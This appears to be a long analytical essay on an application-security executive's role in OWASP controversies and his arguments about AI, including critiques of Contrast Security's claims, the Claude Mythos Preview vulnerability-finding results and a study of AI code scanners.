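On 5 January, OWASP (2016) announced that its board considered the Benchmark useful and worth developing further, but was "not comfortable" that a vendor had used an early and technically limited project to promote its tool. The board moved the Benchmark from Lab status back to Incubator, the level for new projects, until it had several supporters from the community and was independent of vendors. The board applied the same requirements to all OWASP projects and decided to overhaul the rules on using OWASP's name.

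The statement's demand for independence was a criticism of how the project was set up, since a co-founder of Aspect was in charge of a test that a former Aspect product won easily. The statement did not accuse anyone of rigging the tests. Contrast kept using the result, and in February 2016 Naumann said the Benchmark had revealed a "huge competitive advantage".

### The 2017 draft

The next dispute concerned the Top 10 itself. Wichers still led the project when it released a draft for public comment in April 2017. The draft had a new seventh entry, "Insufficient Attack Protection", under which applications should detect, prevent and respond to attacks. To make room for this entry and a new one on poorly protected APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data), the project merged two entries on access control and dropped one on redirects.

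Williams explained the changes in a Contrast Security blog post, *Two New Vulnerabilities added to the OWASP Top 10*. After describing the attack protection entry, he claimed that "Contrast Protect effectively blocks attacks". He then recommended both of the company's products for the entry on APIs. Critics saw the attack protection entry as favouring companies that sold RASP, on a list led by Williams's former business partner.

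Waratek, one of the critics, sold RASP itself and acknowledged that it could presumably benefit from the entry. It wanted the project to replace the entry with a clearly defined risk based on data. Waratek argued that the Top 10 was a list of known risks, that the lack of a particular product or process is not a vulnerability in the usual sense, and that advice on defences would fit better in other OWASP lists. It also thought that even the appearance of a conflict of interest threatened OWASP's credibility, and wanted vendors to supply data but not to lead projects from which they appeared to benefit.

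The entry had supporters outside Contrast. A security blogger who writes as raesene pointed out that most applications already defend themselves by locking an account after several wrong passwords. They could extend this to other obvious signs of an attack. If a form offers five choices and the application receives a sixth, someone has almost certainly tampered with the request. None of this requires a commercial product, and nobody had dismissed the campaign for two-factor login as a sales pitch for companies that make login tokens.

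Raesene was less sure about the lack of data. Testing tools do not record when an application fails to block them, so the usual figures could not measure how common the problem was. In raesene's experience, applications with active defences were very rare.

Williams replied in the security magazine CSO in late April. He rejected the suspicion about motives, as he did for the 2013 complaint. Williams argued that the entry was not only about RASP, since developers could take measures themselves, and named three open-source projects that would help. He added that more than 20 companies were selling RASP, which suggested that customers had a real problem. He also said that he had been teaching the idea for at least 15 years and that the list had included experts' picks before.

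His best argument is that free alternatives existed, so a company could satisfy the entry without buying anything. The number of RASP vendors is a weaker argument, because although Contrast would have had to share the benefit, the critics were complaining about RASP sellers in general. His own blog post also made the complaint more plausible, because it recommended Contrast's products and did not mention the free ones.

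The staff member in charge of OWASP's projects defended the process on the organization's blog while the draft was still open for comment. He called it the most open release so far, with a public call for data and the figures available online. He wrote that he had "seen no violation of OWASP project policy or community norms", and asked anyone who disagreed to send him specifics. This does not answer Waratek's objection to the appearance of a conflict, which did not depend on a broken rule.

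Wichers stopped leading the project in May. Four new leaders, Andrew van der Stock, Brian Glas, Neil Smithline and Torsten Gigler, finished the list and dropped both disputed entries. They based eight categories on data and let more than 500 people in the industry choose the other two in a survey, an approach OWASP still uses. In the final edition, OWASP thanked Wichers and Williams for their work and for "believing in us to get this finished".

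Part of the idea survived in "Insufficient Logging and Monitoring", one of the survey's two choices. This category covers an application's failure to detect attacks, but not its failure to block them. It remains on the current list under a slightly different name.

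## How he came to comment on AI, and what he argues

### Contrast's first AI projects

Six years after the dispute over the 2017 draft, another Contrast executive was in charge of an OWASP top ten. This one covered large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that produce text or code in reply to a prompt. Steve Wilson, then Contrast's chief product officer, started researching their security in spring 2023. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book, he says he had ChatGPT summarise the research, gave it some entries from the web Top 10 and asked it to draft a list for LLMs in a similar format.

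Wilson sent the draft to Williams without mentioning that ChatGPT had written most of it. In The Application Security Podcast's *OWASP Top Ten for LLMs*, Wilson recalled Williams replying that it was "better than what anybody starts with" and that Wilson should submit it to OWASP. Within a couple of weeks, 260 people had joined the working group. OWASP published the list on 1 August, and *Safeguard your Gen AI journey with the OWASP Top 10* (Sotiropoulos and Wilson, 2023) puts the number of contributors at nearly 500. The credit belongs to Wilson and these volunteers, as Williams is known only to have read the first draft and encouraged Wilson to continue.

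Prompt injection, text that makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's, came first on the list. Two days after the list appeared, Contrast announced a feature to find applications vulnerable to this attack. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Contrast Security releases assess feature for LLMs* (2023), the feature reports a vulnerability when a Python application passes a user's input to an LLM through OpenAI's official interface. Contrast already tracked untrusted text into database commands in the same way.

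However, LLMs have no equivalent of parameterised queries, because they take in instructions and other text together. A chatbot also has to pass on what its users type, so a rule like this would flag almost any chatbot. The rule helps a security team find where its applications use LLMs, but it is little help in judging whether an attack would work.

The announcement quoted Wilson, as leader of the OWASP project, calling Contrast the first company to respond to the new list. In 2017, critics had objected to a similar double role. In Wilson's defence, he said the group's experts had repeatedly voted prompt injection to the top, and a July draft already listed it first (OWASP, 2023). The announcement did not mention Williams.

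Contrast had also published its internal policy on using AI that July, under a licence that lets other companies copy and adapt it. David Lindner, now Contrast's chief information security officer, announced this in *Contrast Responsible AI Policy Project*. There is no sign that Williams was involved.

Williams began discussing AI publicly somewhat later. In September 2025, none of the nine latest posts under his name on Contrast Security's blog had AI in its title. He presented a five-minute video for Contrast, *How AI-generated code impacts application layer security*, but its description is mostly about old flaws and third-party code. By 2026 he was discussing AI regularly in interviews, and his biography for that year's OWASP conference said he was "reinventing application security for the AI era".

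### His case in 2026

Williams argues that AI speeds up both writing software and attacking it, while people still check and repair code at roughly the same pace as before. He said in August 2026 that the field had spent twenty years racing to fix each vulnerability before an attacker found it, and concluded that "AI ended that race, and defenders lost it" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*).

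The figures behind this come from Contrast Security's *AppSec Overflow 2026* (2026), a report based on the applications the company monitors. As Markovic summarised it, the average application has 106 findings in the company's own code, 22 of them high or critical, and developers fix 3.4 a month. At that rate, they would need 31 months to clear the list even if nobody added a new flaw, or six and a half months to clear only the high and critical ones. A critical flaw takes 92 days to fix on average. Attackers had working exploits within three weeks for most of the vulnerabilities they exploited in 2025, so a typical critical flaw could be open to attack for about ten weeks.

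Williams's answer is to put defences inside the running application. In *Why Runtime Insight, Not Just Scans, Unlocks Real AppSec Protection* (Pandagle, 2025), he said that blocking attacks there gives developers time to fix flaws as part of their normal work. The argument is sound but limited, and Contrast sells these defences.

He was less convincing on how well the product works. He told Pandagle that most teams could clear their backlog with Contrast in a few weeks and then keep it at zero. But the average of 106 findings, published a year later, comes from applications that Contrast monitors, so its customers' backlogs are not at zero. He also said then that teams fixed 11 vulnerabilities per application each month, three times the 2026 figure, though Contrast may have counted different things in the two years.

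Williams also wants AI to fix vulnerabilities. Contrast's SmartFix writes a fix and a test, and a developer decides whether to accept them. In Techstrong TV's *AI Can Find Every Vulnerability*, he said that people are much more willing to let AI find a flaw than fix one, and called this "kind of crazy". Lindner is more cautious and warns that automatic fixes for harmless code could break working features.

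Williams would eventually like to move away from finding and fixing flaws one at a time, which he calls a "hamster wheel". He told Techstrong TV that AI could do work that companies skip because they have too few experts, such as working out in advance who might attack a system and how. AI would then write the program from a specification that includes the results, and the finished software would come with an assurance argument of the kind Williams wrote about in the 1990s. Cybersecurity Today's *AI-Powered AppSec, OWASP Origins, and Anthropic's "Mythos" Model* summarises a similar proposal from April 2026.

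He accepts that nobody can do this yet, and expects companies' processes and culture to take a decade to change, even with AI. He also thinks the market does not demand secure software, and has welcomed a European Union directive that makes producers liable for defective software. He seems to have warmed to legal liability, which he called "dangerous" in an earlier post on Contrast's blog.

According to Smith, Williams argues that the risk from AI agents, which are LLMs given tools so that they can act, depends on their tools and permissions as well as their models.

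### Deciding what to fix

Williams thinks that if developers cannot fix everything, the choice of what to fix should be based on evidence from running applications. He says that applications load only 38% of the open-source libraries packaged with them, and that only 1 to 2% of findings matter. The second figure is imprecise. He told Techstrong TV that 95% of findings could not be exploited, and a few minutes later agreed when the host, Alan Shimel, suggested 98 or 99%.

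Suppose a scanner reports 500 vulnerabilities in the open-source libraries of the online shop, and its developers fix 3.4 a month:

| What the shop fixes | Findings | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 500 | 12 years |
| Only libraries that the application loads | 190 | Nearly 5 years |
| Only the 2% that matter | 10 | 3 months |

The idea is attractive because the saving is enormous. But the second row is based on the assumptions that flaws are spread evenly across the libraries and that the shop has watched the application long enough to see every library it uses. For example, a library used only for the year-end accounts will look idle in June.

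An attacker can also make an application load a library. Many applications turn stored data back into program objects, which is called deserialisation. In Java, an attacker who controls the data can sometimes name a class from a library that the application packages but never uses, and Java will load it. Untrusted deserialisation was the most common confirmed exploit in Contrast's own 2026 report.

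The last row holds only if the sorting is very accurate. If the shop is wrong about 1% of the 490 findings it sets aside, about five dangerous flaws stay in the application, half as many as it fixed. Runtime evidence is therefore a good reason to fix some flaws first, but a weaker reason to leave the rest unfixed.

### The results of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an LLM that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, and Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described how they put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, identifies a possible vulnerability, runs the program to test it, and writes a report with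 a working demonstration. It therefore has evidence from running code, but no information about how any particular company uses the program.

Williams was impressed but doubted that much would change. He told Techstrong TV that, by estimates he had seen, Mythos cost about as much as a human tester and 40 or 50 times as much as traditional tools. He compared the search for flaws to Bitcoin mining, in which each find is harder than the last. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs against the operating system OpenBSD and got several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. That is more than a scan usually costs, but it is cheap for finding flaws in a system known for its security.

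The cost has not kept the numbers down. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) those for November, which include other Claude models:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
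| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

More than nine in ten of the reviewed flaws were real, which is evidence against dismissing findings just because they were made without production data. But the reviewed flaws were probably not a random sample, because Anthropic sends the most severe candidates for checking first. Anthropic also counts a flaw as confirmed even if the code "isn't typically reachable", so a confirmed flaw could still be a low priority for Williams, who cares about reachability.

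Mythos did worse at rating the severity of its findings. Help Net Security reported on 27 findings with published ratings, and the model had rated 13 too high and one too low. It rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates other programs' tasks, as critical. The maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of the 198 reports they checked earlier, but the maintainers know better how people deploy their software. This supports Williams's view that source code alone is a poor guide to priorities.

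The repair figures also support him, although there are two versions of them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported the security firm VulnCheck's count of only 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explained that 217 flaws have the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while maintainers have released patches for 629. Maintainers have therefore fixed between 4% and 12% of the reported flaws. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has its own reasons to be critical, but the backlog is large on either count. Some of it is recent, since Anthropic made more than two-thirds of its reports after May.

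Checking is also slow. Anthropic said in October, in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity". It had started sending unchecked reports to projects that asked for them. The results at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were poor. VulnCheck counted 34 published reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Curl had rejected 19, accepted six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine.

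VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. That is under 0.5%, even lower than Williams's 1 to 2%. But this includes only known attacks so far, and many of these flaws could be exploitable even if no one has tried.

Williams's method is also less useful to the maintainers of a library than to the companies that use it. A company can monitor its own applications and put off fixing a library they never load, but the library's maintainers cannot put off the fix, because somebody else loads it. Runtime protection would not help much with many of these flaws either. They are often memory errors in C programs, such as operating systems and video software, whereas Contrast's sensors monitor web applications in languages such as Java and Python.

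### The 5% study

Contrast's best-known evidence against relying on AI scanners is its finding that three of them agreed on only 5% of their results. Lindner described the tests in the company's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, and Contrast repeated the figure in its August report. Williams endorsed the report, but Lindner's team ran the study.

The researchers ran three tools on a Java application of 50,000 lines:

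| Tool | Model | Findings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple scan | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 | $3 |
| Several AI agents, each looking for one type of flaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | $50 |
| Claude Security, Anthropic's own scanner | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | $236 |

They counted 59 different findings. All three tools reported the same three, which gives the 5% figure. The totals are slightly inconsistent, because if the tools made 63 findings in total and all reported the same three, there could be at most 57 different ones.

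The 5% also sounds worse than it is. One tool reported only eight findings, so all three could have shared at most eight. Even with the most overlap possible, the figure would have been 22%. Two of the tools used the same model, and none used Mythos.

The inconsistency between repeat scans is more worrying. When the team ran the simple scan three times on the same code, only 17% of its findings appeared every time. With Opus the figure was 25%. A company that scans once a month could not tell whether a flaw absent from the latest results had been fixed or just missed.

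In another test, the simple scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings in an application of 1.8 million lines. Having an engineer check them all would cost about $128,000, at half an hour per finding and $72 an hour. One "critical" database injection involved a fixed name that no user could change. A sensor that follows user input would not have reported it, so the example suits Williams's argument well.

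The most interesting result is less favourable to instrumentation, which has trouble with the type of flaw involved. The two clearest real flaws were a way around an authorisation check and a missing ownership check, the same kind of flaw that let the online shop's customers read each other's invoices. The agents and Claude Security both found them in code that had already been through years of static analysis, dynamic scanning, IAST, RASP and manual testing.

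Contrast Security acknowledged that AI scanners are good at finding such flaws and advised customers to keep using them during development. It concluded that the biggest gap for most organisations is "runtime visibility", which it sells. The study cannot support that conclusion, because the researchers did not run Contrast's tools on the same code.
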